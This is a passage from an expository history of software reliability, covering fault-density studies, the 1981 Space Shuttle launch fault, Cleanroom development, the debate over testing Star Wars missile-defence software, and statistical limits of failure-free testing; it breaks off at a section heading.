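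Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, doubted that such descriptions exist. He expected a specification precise enough for a machine to be about as long as the program and as likely to contain mistakes. That is plausible for a payroll system but wrong for sorting, where two short conditions are enough however complicated the program is. Whether there is continuity between short and long programs therefore depends partly on what the long program has to do. Maurer accepted that the cost of proof was still absurd in 1979, and offered, for about $10,000, to prove a two-page program that wrote cheques.

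The sceptics' forecast about large software held in practice for a long time. Hoare (1996), who had helped to establish the field of program proof, found that proof played only a small direct part in large-scale programming. Engineers got reliability from inspections, tests, defensive design and the removal of faults from products already in use. He thought the main contribution of formal methods was a framework of concepts. Machine-checked proofs of substantial programs came later.

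The sceptics' trust in readers looks less secure. People read Bentley's program and proof for two decades, but the fault came to light only when the same mistake in Java broke a user's program. Reviewers had passed most of the programs in Gerhart and Yelowitz's collection. But once someone suspected a fault in one of these programs, they could read all of it, trace an example by hand and work out exactly which inputs would make it fail.

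Suppose five people each read a program from beginning to end, and each has an even chance of noticing any given fault. The chance that all five miss a given fault is 1/32. If the program has four faults, the chance that the readers find all of them is 88%. For Mills's 35,000-line system, which had about ninety faults, the chance is 6%, even if the readers stay equally alert to the last page. A short program can still have faults, but people have a realistic chance of finding them all. That chance is lower if the readers tend to overlook the same fault, as nearly everyone who read a binary search before 2006 seems to have done.

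## 1975 to 2000: Fault counts in large systems, ordinary and exceptional

The tables for Dijkstra's argument used a round figure of one fault per thousand lines. Researchers have since counted faults in real projects and calculated the fault density, which is the number of faults found per thousand lines.

Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, gives a crude estimate of one to ten faults per thousand lines in professional programs when customers receive them. According to Mills, programmers ordinarily make about 50 errors per thousand lines and remove nine in ten of them by debugging, which leaves five. At 50 errors per thousand lines, a ten-line program has about a 60% chance of being right when its author first runs it, and a hundred-line program less than 1%. A million-line system released with five faults per thousand lines would have 5,000 faults.

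### What a fault count leaves out

Researchers can only count the faults that somebody has found. Suppose two 10,000-line programs contain 100 faults each. The first program's team tests hard and finds 80, and the second program's team finds 20. The second program appears to have a quarter of the first one's fault density, but it has four times as many faults left.

Fenton and Ohlsson studied telephone software at Ericsson. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in components that caused almost no trouble in use, according to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*. One suggested reason is that the number of faults found before release depends on how hard people test.

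This pattern doesn't hold in every system. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, records that two later teams repeated the study and found instead that components with many faults before release also tended to have many afterwards. One of these replications, *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013), used five consecutive releases of a large telecommunications system. A high fault count before release may therefore be followed by few faults or many, depending on the project.

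A "line" can also mean several things. The largest-of-four program has five lines as printed, but a programmer who starts a new line after each "then" would make it eight. One fault in it gives a rate of 200 faults per thousand lines in the first layout and 125 in the second. Some researchers count only executable lines, and others count statements. Moller and Paulish, who studied software at Siemens, counted only the lines that programmers had added or changed since the previous version.

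People also disagree about what to count as a fault. For the first year of the *New York Times* system, Mills gives a rate of 0.1 errors per thousand lines, which covers only the definite errors. Including the changes that could be classed either way raises the rate to 0.2, and counting all 25 changes raises it to 0.3.

A twofold or threefold difference between projects may therefore mean very little. Comparisons within one project are safer, because the same people usually counted the same things.

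### Are small components worse?

Basili and Perricone (1984), in *Software errors and complexity*, compared components of different sizes in a Fortran program of about 90,000 lines. They expected more faults per line in larger components but found fewer. The table combines fault densities from *Optimal function length* (2023), a re-analysis on the blog The Shape of Code, with component counts from Malaiya (2000), *Module Size & Defect Density*.

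| Lines in the component | Number of components | Faults per 1,000 lines, all components | Faults per 1,000 lines, only components with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 50 | 258 | 16.0 | 65.0 |
| 51 to 100 | 70 | 12.6 | 33.3 |
| 101 to 150 | 26 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| 151 to 200 | 13 | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| over 200 | 3 | 6.4 | 9.7 |

Several later researchers reported that fault density falls with size and then rises again. They put the best size at anywhere from 83 statements to 877 lines. Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection*, also found medium-sized components the most reliable for their length. He put the best size at 200 to 400 lines, whatever the programming language.

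Hatton explained this with a theory of memory. Psychologists had found that people can hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory. He suggested that a programmer makes fewer mistakes with a component that fits there, and more with one that overflows into long-term memory, where recall is less reliable. In his theory, a component that is too small also does badly, because it leaves part of short-term memory unused. In a later article, he called any approach that can split a system into many small components "fundamentally wrong".

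If Hatton was right, the advice to divide programs into small, separately checked pieces would be harmful. But his theory doesn't obviously explain the figure of 200 lines. That many lines contain far more than seven pieces of information unless the programmer groups them into larger ideas, and someone would have to show which groups programmers use.

Rosenberg raised a more basic objection. Fault density is faults divided by size, so plotting it against size means plotting a ratio against its own denominator. This can produce a falling curve even when faults and size are unrelated. *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the problem with deaths from lung cancer. The death rate rises with the number of packs smoked per day. If we divide the rate by the number of packs, the result is highest for the lightest smokers and lowest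 at about three-quarters of a pack, which wrongly suggests that this is the safest amount to smoke.

El-Emam and colleagues also quote an approximate formula for the effect. Let v be the standard deviation of the fault counts divided by their mean, and let w be the same ratio for the sizes. If faults and sizes are unrelated, the correlation between fault density and size is about

r = −w / √(v² + w²)

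When v and w are equal, r is about −0.71. A researcher could easily mistake that for strong evidence that small components are worse, although it results entirely from the division.

Despite the objection, Basili and Perricone's larger components did have fewer known faults per line. The comparison with smoking is also imperfect, because smokers have no fixed number of packs to get through, while a project has a fairly fixed amount of program to write and can choose how to divide it. Faults per line are relevant to that choice, but a designer can't tell from the falling curve whether merging small components would remove any faults.

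The last column of the table also leaves out components with no known fault, which makes short components look worse than they are. Suppose every line is equally risky, with ten faults per thousand lines on average. Only about 22% of 25-line components will contain a fault, but those that do will have a density of about 45 per thousand. About 92% of 250-line components will contain a fault, and their density will be about 11. The short components will therefore look about four times as fault-prone as the long ones, even though the risk per line is the same. In the table, density falls by a factor of 6.7 from the shortest components to the longest when only faulty components are counted, but by 2.5 when all components are counted. The group of longest components has only three members, so even the 2.5 is uncertain.

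Researchers can avoid the division by plotting the number of faults against size. *Optimal function length* did this for two of the older data sets. In one, from IBM, the number of faults grew roughly as the square root of length, so a component twice as long had about 41% more faults. In the other, from a military communications system, a component twice as long had about 62% more. Both data sets leave out components without faults, so the true growth is probably steeper.

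El-Emam and colleagues tested whether components become more likely to contain faults only above a certain size. They studied two telecommunications systems and a word processor, which had 83, 174 and 69 classes (components that combine data with the operations on it). For each class, they recorded whether it contained a fault that had caused a failure in actual use. They then compared a model in which the chance of a fault rises smoothly with size to one in which it starts rising only at a threshold. They found no threshold in any of the systems, with any of four measures of size.

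The finding that longer components contain more faults has held up, though the number of faults may grow more slowly than length. There is no good evidence for a best component size. The dispute was only about how to divide a program, and none of the evidence suggests that a large program as a whole has fewer faults than a small one.

### Faults between components

One explanation for the higher fault density in small components is that some faults occur regardless of a component's length. Basili and Perricone, among others, suggested that interface faults are spread fairly evenly over components. These faults involve what one component relies on another to provide, such as a number in a particular unit or a list in a particular order. A short component would then have about as many of them as a long one, and so more per line.

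Suppose each component has an average of 0.3 interface faults, plus five other faults per thousand lines. A 25-line component then averages 0.425 faults, or 17 per thousand lines, and a 225-line component averages 1.425, or 6.3 per thousand. These densities are close to the 16.0 and 6.4 that Basili and Perricone found in their smallest and largest groups, though the same assumptions give densities too low for the groups in between. The calculation shows that small components could have the highest density even if their programmers were equally careful with every line, but it doesn't prove that interface faults were the reason.

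*The theory of relative dependency* supports this explanation. It reports strong evidence that smaller components have more connections to others for their length, and that reorganising existing code makes this worse. Splitting a component in two makes each half easier to understand but creates a new interface that somebody can get wrong. Dijkstra and Mills wanted pieces with short, exact descriptions, and the extra interfaces are a reason to care more about those descriptions than about the number of lines.

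Moller and Paulish recorded how many components programmers had to change to repair each fault in three releases of a 750,000-line product. Between 15% and 23% of the faults required changes to more than one component. A short program that stands alone can't have a fault of this kind, since it has only one component. Its programmer can still be wrong about how the machine behaves, as Bentley was in his binary search, or about what the user wanted.

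Misunderstood requirements are also more likely in a large system, because it has more users and more people have to agree on what it should do. Hoare thought that, of the projects that were cancelled or failed to deliver, by far the greatest number had begun to go wrong while people were still working out what the customer needed. Faster or more careful programming doesn't help at that point. He thought strict management was needed mainly to stop teams from programming too soon.

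Interface faults usually appear during integration, when a team first runs the components together. Mills compares two parts of the software that IBM produced for NASA's Skylab space laboratory between 1971 and 1974. One team wrote the flight software with the methods used for Apollo. Another used structured programming to write the simulator for training astronauts, and worked from the top down so that programmers could check each line against existing lines.

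Most projects in that period needed much more computer time during integration to deal with unexpected problems. The simulator team's computer use stayed level, and its productivity was about three times its level on Apollo. The flight software team did about as well as before. The two parts and the two teams differed in other ways, and Mills advocated the method, but the comparison suggests that teams can prevent many interface faults by deciding early and exactly what each component must do.

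### The fault that stopped the first Space Shuttle launch

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch of the first Space Shuttle, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup flight software and could not synchronise it with the main software. Garman (1981), who was deputy chief of the software division at NASA's Johnson Space Center, explains why in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*.

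The Shuttle had five computers. Four ran identical software written by IBM. NASA wanted the craft to work fully after one failure and return safely after a second. Three computers can outvote a broken one, so NASA needed four to have three left after the first failure. But voting does not protect against a software fault, because all four computers would produce the same wrong output. In 1976 the project therefore decided to run different software on the fifth.

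Rockwell International wrote this backup in California, with its own operating system. Rockwell used the same requirements, programming language and compiler as IBM, so a mistake in any of those could still affect all five computers. The backup monitored the data that the main computers requested from the Shuttle's equipment, so it would be ready to take over. If a request came at an unexpected time, the backup treated it as a sign of a fault and stopped monitoring that part of the equipment.

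When the first main computer was switched on, it needed the current time to choose when to start its repeated tasks. Four computers that each read a clock would get slightly different times, so they normally used the time of the next entry in a list of scheduled tasks, which was the same on all of them and only slightly in the future. The list was supposed to be empty when the first computer started, and if it was, the computer read its clock instead.

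About two years before the flight, programmers had inserted a shared routine that ran before this calculation. The routine contained a short delay, which put an entry in the list, so the list was no longer empty. The delay was short enough to keep the time in the entry close enough to the real time. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay slightly to stop the routine from overloading the computer during flight. The longer delay created a 1 in 67 chance of trouble each time the first computer started.

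Suppose the real time is 12:00:00.00, the list contains an entry for 12:00:00.05, and the calculated start is 12:00:00.03. The start is still in the future, but the computer takes the list entry as the current time, so it treats the start as past and moves it one cycle later. This shift made nearly all the main software run one cycle late, except for a few tasks that did not depend on the calculation. One of those tasks requested data that the backup was listening for. The request appeared to arrive a cycle early, so the backup stopped listening.

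The engineers understood most of the fault by Friday afternoon, and restarting the computers that night cleared the problem. NASA launched on Sunday, but the engineers did not find the original cause until about eight hours after the launch.

Someone who read only the shared routine or only the start-time calculation would have had little reason to suspect a fault. Garman thought no program then available for tracing connections in code could have found the link between them. Testing might have found the fault, but it had only a 1 in 67 chance of appearing at each complete start, so testers needed about 46 complete starts for an even chance of seeing it once. Most simulations began from a saved point because a complete start was expensive, and many laboratories couldn't have reproduced the fault anyway. It apparently did occur in one laboratory about four months before the flight, but testers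 there could easily have mistaken it for an equipment problem.

The fault would not have endangered the flight, and without the backup it would have done no harm. People on the project still argued about whether the backup made the whole system more reliable, because it protected against one sort of failure but also made possible a mismatch between the backup and the main software.

Garman said the software had been very expensive and had involved hundreds of programmers and analysts, thousands of hours of testing and millions of pages of documents. He blamed complexity rather than any one programmer. He also doubted that the theorists' methods would have solved the problem, because those methods depended on completing the requirements before design and the design before coding. In his experience, projects had to keep changing their software and would always give up some reliability to save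 time and money. He therefore asked researchers for reliable ways to modify programs.

### Programmers who did not run their own code

Mills was more confident that a change of method could prevent faults. He called his method Cleanroom, after the rooms where computer chips are made and dust is kept out. The programmers write a component from its specification and check it by reasoning, first alone and then in a team, without running it. Testers are the first to run the system, using inputs chosen at random to match expected use. The team builds the system in stages and uses the test results from each stage to estimate the system's reliability and improve the work on the next.

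Mills thought programmers should not test their own components, because debugging led them to concentrate on the failure in front of them, so they removed a simple mistake and introduced a subtler one elsewhere. The change that lengthened the delay in the Shuttle software was a repair of this kind. Mills also thought that programmers reasoned less carefully when they knew they could debug later. By his account, the errors that remained after programmers checked their code by reasoning were mostly simple blunders that tests could easily find.

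Mills reported that teams using the method produced code with fewer than five errors per thousand lines before anyone had run it, compared with the usual 50. His main example was the 35,000-line language system, which had 2.5 errors per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of about 280 lines has an even chance of being right at the first run, compared with about 14 lines at the usual rate.

The improvement may be partly due to the programmers. Mills said one benefit of Cleanroom was that managers could select programmers who could produce satisfactory programs without debugging. A team chosen that way would probably make fewer mistakes with any method. To separate the effect of the method from that of the people, a manager would have to randomly assign similar programmers to Cleanroom or ordinary development.

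Counting errors per line could also make a program look worse than it was. The developers of the language system avoided arrays, which are numbered lists whose elements a program can reach in any order, because arrays make programs harder to prove correct. Independent estimates suggested that each instruction did up to five times as much as in an ordinary design. If so, 2.5 errors per thousand lines might correspond to as few as 0.5 per thousand lines of a longer, more conventional program.

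The earlier *New York Times* project provides a rare count of components that were right at the first attempt. About half of the project's components were correct as soon as they compiled, although nobody had made this a goal. That rate is impressive for individual components, but by Dijkstra's formula, ten of them would all be right only about once in 1,000 times.

Mills preferred to count errors released per person-year of work. A complicated program tends to have more errors per line, but it also takes more work per line, so he thought this measure made fairer comparisons. The *New York Times* system was released with about one error per person-year, a target that had seemed impossible. A large system takes more person-years, so even at a constant rate it would contain more errors at release.

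### Why software with thousands of faults works

Hoare admitted that people like him had expected software to be much less reliable than it turned out to be. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. He cited an analysis by Mackenzie in which only ten or so of several thousand computer-related deaths were due to software errors. Most of those deaths were caused by wrong doses in radiation treatment for cancer.

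Hoare compared faults to two kinds of mosquito. The first kind bites immediately, so people can find and swat it. The second hardly ever bites, and people can live comfortably with a large swarm of it. Users run the same small part of a program over and over, so programmers soon remove the faults in that part, and most of the remaining faults are of the second kind.

Hoare gave a rough calculation for a mature system. Suppose users discover 100 new faults a year, and each is so rare that it would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such faults. If programmers repair every fault users discover, they remove 100 a year and need 1,000 years to remove a fifth of them. Their repairs may also introduce new faults. He thought that at that stage both the supplier and the customer were better off leaving the faults alone.

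The calculation assumes that all the faults are about equally rare and that people keep using the software in the same way. A new version often raises the failure rate again because it adds new code, and old code may receive inputs it has never had before. An attacker searching for rare faults also uses the software very differently from an ordinary user.

Programmers also limited the damage that faults could do. In some systems, separate programs checked important tables for implausible entries and reset them to safe values, which increased the average time between crashes from hours to months. Other systems could restart so quickly that hardly anyone noticed. These measures suited telephone exchanges, which can lose an occasional call, but Hoare warned that losing data in air traffic control would be quite different. The measures also added code, and he noted that nobody knew how much the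 extra code reduced reliability.

*Why software has bugs* gives the simpler explanation that programmers could write software without faults, but that it would cost more than most customers want to pay. People do pay for correctness where it matters enough, and the essay's main example is the modern processor, which has about a billion transistors and is usually free of faults because manufacturers spend heavily on formal verification. The essay predicts that software will become correct in the same way once people are willing to pay.

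Hoare's account is partly consistent with this. He reported that comprehensive testing of critical space software quadrupled costs, and few makers of office software would accept that. Garman also saw projects choose speed over reliability. Most companies never tried to make faultless software, so the faults in most commercial software are weak evidence that making it is impossible.

But the essay also asks readers when they last heard of a fault in their car's software. We would expect to hear of none if the software had no faults, but also if it had thousands that hardly ever caused a failure. A processor is a better example, though its specification is unusually exact and changes much less than the requirements of a spacecraft or a payroll department.

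More money can buy more readers, tests and proofs. It is less clear that it can buy a complete statement of what a large system should do if the people who want the system don't yet know. The Shuttle project spent a great deal and still had a fault that resulted from two reasonable changes. The argument from cost is right that running the complete start sequence more often in the laboratory would probably have found that fault. But the project would have had to know that those runs were worth paying for over other tests.

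## 1985 to 1987: The dispute over missile-defence software that could not be tried out

In March 1983, President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, part of the US Defense Department, began research into weapons that would shoot missiles down in flight, and the press called the project "Star Wars". Nobody could run the software for such a system under real conditions before an actual attack.

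The system's computers would have to detect an attack, predict where each missile was going, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check whether each shot had worked. The organisation set up a panel to advise on this "battle management" software. One member was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the organisation asked him to join in May 1985, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter.

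In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) objected that nobody would ever have good reason to believe that the missile-defence software would work when it was needed. He said that he had no general objection to weapons work.

### Why a few tests are enough for a beam

Parnas started from the difference between continuous and discrete systems. In a continuous system, such as a beam under a load, a small change in the input produces a correspondingly small change in the output. Suppose an engineer knows that each extra tonne makes a beam sag by at most 2 millimetres more, and measures the sag at every whole number of tonnes from 0 to 50. Any load in between is within half a tonne of a measured load, so its sag is within 1 millimetre of a measured sag. Fifty-one measurements therefore cover infinitely many loads. The rule fails if the beam buckles, so the engineer must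 also keep the load within the normal range.

Because programs are discrete, a small change in input can cause a large change in output. In Java's faulty binary search, raising the sum of low and high by one can change the middle position from 1,073,741,823 to −1,073,741,824. A tester could try a million smaller sums without finding the fault.

Before computers, engineers built discrete systems with few enough states to test them all. Computer hardware has far more states, but much of it consists of many copies of a few small circuits. For example, a circuit that adds two 27-bit integers can consist of 27 copies of a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry. The large circuit has 2^54 possible inputs, but the small one has only 2^3 = 8, so an engineer can test the small circuit completely and then reason about how the copies connect.

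Software rarely has this repeated structure. A program that remembers only twenty 32-bit integers has 2^640 possible states, more than 10^192. Like Dijkstra and Mills, Parnas wanted programmers to build software from small components, but he thought interactions between the components would still cause surprises. Mathematical logic could in principle replace the engineer's continuous mathematics, but he found that the formulas describing a program were often harder to understand than the program.

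This part of his argument depends on the size of the program. The output of a short program also jumps, but a reader can see where. Anyone who reads the binary search and knows the largest integer the machine can store can test sums just below and just above that limit. In a large system, nobody has a complete list of the places where a jump can occur.

### Software that becomes reliable in use

Parnas explained that much large software works, despite being so hard to understand, because programming is "a trial and error craft". A teacher had told him that he taught beginners to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine should do first, then what it should do next. This works for short programs. As branches and loops accumulate, the programmer has to remember every route to each line and what each stored value means on each route, and eventually makes a mistake. When several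 computers work at once, there is no single order of events to follow.

According to Parnas, programmers got away with this because they didn't expect to be right the first time. They spent at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it. Managers released it once the rate of new errors was acceptably low, and users learned to avoid the remaining errors. Military software went through the same process. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and people had written debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

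In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to write a second version of an existing real-time program, using methods that academics recommended, so they could compare the two versions. They expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. By then his team had shown that it could write complete and precise requirements for military software, but not yet that the methods led to reliable code that was fast and small enough.

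He concluded that the methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. They also worked best for people who had built something similar before. His team had unexpected trouble with a component meant to hide the mathematical model of the Earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed one like it. The designers of a battle-management system for missile defence would also lack that experience, since nobody had ever built one.

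### A war without a rehearsal

The missile-defence software would get no such period of correction. The war would last less than two hours, which left no time to find a fault, repair it and start again. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before the war, and Parnas knew of no large software system that had been installed without such tests. Even a minor change to a military aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flight tests, and faults still appeared in combat.

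Programmers would have to make assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys looked and moved, and the enemy could change some of these characteristics on the day of the battle. The enemy could also jam communications and destroy some of the computers, so the programmers could not know which parts of their system would still be running. The software had to meet strict deadlines, but nobody could work out the heaviest load in advance, because it depended on what the enemy launched.

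Designers can build systems that keep working when parts fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only when designers knew from experience which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A telephone exchange comes close to meeting these conditions, but a missile-defence system would meet none of them during a nuclear attack.

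Parnas described himself as "not a modest man" and thought he understood software engineering as well as anyone he knew. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect twenty years of research to change this.

### What a proof would have proved

Parnas doubted that proofs could make up for the lack of realistic testing, even though a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried. Every proof he had seen was for a program of well under 500 lines that did an easily defined mathematical task, though researchers have since proved much larger programs correct. He also doubted that people should trust a long proof that only its author had read. He knew of only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions.

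The AI researcher John McCarthy replied in a draft statement, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. This is a fair reply to the point about size, since the 500-line limit came from the tools of 1985.

Proving the program correct doesn't answer Parnas's other objection, that there was no trustworthy specification to prove it against. Suppose the software has to treat an object in space as a decoy if it cools faster than a certain rate. One line of code can do this, and it is easy to prove that the line meets the specification. If the enemy puts a small heater in each decoy, the decoys will cool more slowly and the defence will waste shots on them, although the program is still correct. Parnas wrote that, even if someone gave him a proof of the battle software, he would not know what the proof meant.

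For the same reason, he expected little from "automatic programming", in which a computer writes the program from a specification. He did not expect help from the artificial intelligence of the time either, which often meant programs built from rules of thumb that human experts supplied. Developers added a rule whenever they found a case that the existing rules didn't cover, and the resulting programs were hard to predict. He also asked whether any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

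### The panel's case for loosely connected parts

The rest of the panel answered in December 1985, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. One of its members was Richard Lipton, a co-author of the 1979 attack on program proofs. The group conceded to Parnas that the software "will contain errors" because of its size, that nobody could test the whole system except in a war, and that no breakthrough would allow people to write ten million lines without a fault. It still concluded that technology that could be developed in the next several years could produce suitable software.

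The group's solution was to change what the software had to do. Contractors had designed the weapons and sensors first and left the software until later. Some of their plans required every part of the system to share a single up-to-date picture of the battle. The group instead proposed a hierarchy like an army's chain of command, in which small clusters of satellites would each attack the missiles within their own range and send only summaries to the level above.

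Satellites that chose their targets independently would waste some ammunition, because two might shoot at the same missile. In preliminary simulations of the first minutes after launch, they needed only about 20% more shots than a perfectly coordinated system. The group thought simpler software was worth the extra shots, since extra weapons cost money but excessively complicated software could not be produced "at any cost".

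Independent parts would also make testing easier. The group pointed out that the United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, but people believed they would work because each could be tested separately. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war. The group wanted to test satellite groups one at a time and estimate in the same way how well the whole defence would work.

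Having each group count separately answers Dijkstra's formula. If a hundred groups each work with probability 0.8 and all have to work, the chance of success is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. If each group counts separately, about 80 will work, and the chance that fewer than 65 do is below one in a thousand.

But the second calculation assumes that the groups fail independently. Suppose instead that they all run the same software, and the enemy's decoys have a 20% chance of defeating it. Each group still works with probability 0.8, but there is now a 20% chance that all hundred fail together. Testing the groups separately would not reveal this risk, because the testers would not know which decoys to include.

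The Eastport Study Group wanted different suppliers to write different software for different groups, which would make shared faults less likely. It also asked for research into whether separate programming teams tend to make the same mistakes. Teams would very likely make the same mistakes about decoys, since they would all depend on the same intelligence about the enemy.

The group relied on simulation for what testing could not cover. It proposed several independently built simulators, teams to invent attacks, and regular exercises that would send simulated data to satellites already in orbit. It thought that very thorough simulation could largely, though not completely, replace ordinary testing. But the system would still need some coordination, such as choosing which warheads to attack in mid-flight so that no city's last line of defence faced too many at once, and the group admitted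 that the software for this was difficult to test directly. New sensors also commonly produce surprises when first used, as the group noted, and a simulator can't reproduce those its builders haven't thought of.

### "We can't test it" and "We can build it"

The two sides met in a public debate at MIT in 1985. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued against the software, and Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, argued for it. When the moderator said that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, some of the audience laughed, because it is hard to keep many separate computers in agreement at every moment. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, describes a course based on the recording of the debate.

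Cohen gave the Space Shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch at the last second, but the president can't telephone the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a nuclear war. When the launch fault appeared in 1981, NASA postponed the flight by two days.

Parnas proposed a practical standard, the confidence people have that their car will start when they turn the key, which comes from having started it many times. Bowyer compared six kinds of computer system, including telephone exchanges, nuclear power plants and fighter jets, and found that only missile defence had all the complications on his list. Fighter jets also face an intelligent enemy, but air forces fly them many times and can correct their software after a failure.

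Bowyer summed up the debate, with some simplification, as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thought Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. He was right if the question is whether anyone could be confident beforehand that the system would work. Seitz's design would have made some faults less likely and others less harmful, but it could not provide evidence about an attack that nobody had seen.

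The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas took literally Reagan's goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete, which required a defence that could be trusted. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they could be useful by making Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence that might fail completely could still create that doubt, but it could not justify giving up the threat of retaliation.

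Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the project, including whether anyone could meet the software requirements. In May 1988 the office reported a significant probability that the software would cause a catastrophic failure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputed the finding. Nobody built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so there was no outcome to show who was right.

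### The difficulty that no tool removes

Frederick Brooks, who wrote a well-known book on managing software projects, predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single invention would make software in general ten times cheaper or more reliable within a decade. He divided the difficulties of programming into accidental ones, which come from the tools and languages people use, and essential ones, which come from what the software has to do.

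A payroll program has to handle court-ordered deductions. If the programmer writes it in machine instructions, keeping track of where each number is stored is an accidental difficulty that a better language removes. The rules for the deductions are an essential difficulty, because the program is wrong if it leaves them out. Courts and legislatures made these rules, often without any unifying principle.

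Brooks's prediction follows from simple arithmetic. If a fraction a of the work is accidental and a perfect tool removes all of it, the work shrinks to 1 − a of what it was, which is an improvement by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

If half the work is accidental, the best possible tool only doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires nine-tenths of the work to be accidental. By most estimates, high-level languages had already improved productivity at least fivefold, so they must have removed at least four-fifths of the earlier work. Brooks doubted that nine-tenths of what was left was still accidental. He thought errors in expressing a design were minor compared with errors in the design itself, so perfect tools for expressing it would leave most of the faults in place.

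On this account, no tool can remove the work of deciding exactly what a system should do, designing it and testing that design. This work accounts for part of the gap between short and large programs, and it grows faster than the program. A building can be made larger by adding identical floors, but programmers turn repeated code into a single subroutine, so a larger program consists mostly of more distinct parts. Brooks also warned that describing a program without its complexity often leaves out its essence. If so, large systems will often have no short, exact descriptions of the kind Dijkstra and Mills relied on.

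Brooks thought several improvements together could bring a tenfold gain. He recommended buying existing software, building prototypes to find out what users need, and growing a system gradually while people use it. Parnas had similarly found that people often can't settle the requirements until they can "play with the system", and the Eastport Study Group quoted Brooks's earlier advice to plan to throw the first version away. All of them expected developers to learn from trying things out, but they disagreed about how much anyone could learn from a simulated war.

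### Size and the missing rehearsal

Parnas wrote that many of the system's difficulties were "independent of size", and at MIT he said the same of his argument as a whole. That is true of his central argument but not of everything in the essays. The table shows how far each of his reasons would still apply if the program were short, or if people could rehearse the war realistically.

| Parnas's reason for distrust | If the program were ten lines long | If people could rehearse the war |
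|---|---|---|
| Too many states to test or understand | Disappears | Remains, but rehearsals expose the commonest failures |
| Proofs reach only short programs | Disappears | Remains, but matters less |
| Many components that change separately | Disappears | Remains |
| No chance to correct faults in use | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| No trustworthy specification | Remains | Shrinks, if the rehearsal includes the enemy's real weapons |

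The first three rows explain why a large program will probably contain faults when it first runs. Telephone exchanges had these problems too, and worked well after years of correction. The last two rows explain why nobody could tell whether the remaining faults would matter in the war. The one-line decoy test has these last two problems even though it contains no fault.

The short largest-of-four program needs no rehearsal, because its specification is complete and no enemy can change what "largest" means. Parnas's argument rules out justified confidence in an untried program of any length when its specification depends on facts that people can learn only by using it.

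By 2002 American planners were preparing for a handful of missiles from a small state or an accidental launch, instead of tens of thousands of warheads from the Soviet Union. Bowyer found that most people who accepted Parnas's argument about the original system still thought this smaller one might work. He suggested that they were imagining a defence with enough spare capacity to survive some failures. Spare capacity helps if a few weapons miss, but much less if the software classifies every warhead as a decoy.

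Bowyer also describes a dispute over a contractor's software for telling warheads from decoys. A former employee alleged that the software performed far worse than the company had reported. A review team found the programs "well designed" and said they worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

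## 1984 to 2012: How much confidence failure-free tests can give

Parnas's standard for trusting software was a record of working, like that of a car that has started many times before. Statisticians can calculate how much confidence such a record justifies.

Suppose a program fails each test with probability p, and the result of one test has no effect on the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, such a run is very unlikely, so anyone who sees one has reason to think that p is small. Statisticians usually rule out every value of p that would have given the run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value is the solution of

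(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a car has started 1,000 times without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its chance of not starting next time is below 0.3%. A single failure in the 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47%. For software that runs continuously, we can count hours instead of tests:

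| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The calculation uses only the test results, so the limit is the same for a ten-line program as for one of ten million lines. The calculation holds only if testers choose inputs in the proportions that occur in real use, can tell right answers from wrong ones, and leave the program unchanged. Nobody could meet the first condition for the missile-defence software.

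### One failure in a billion hours

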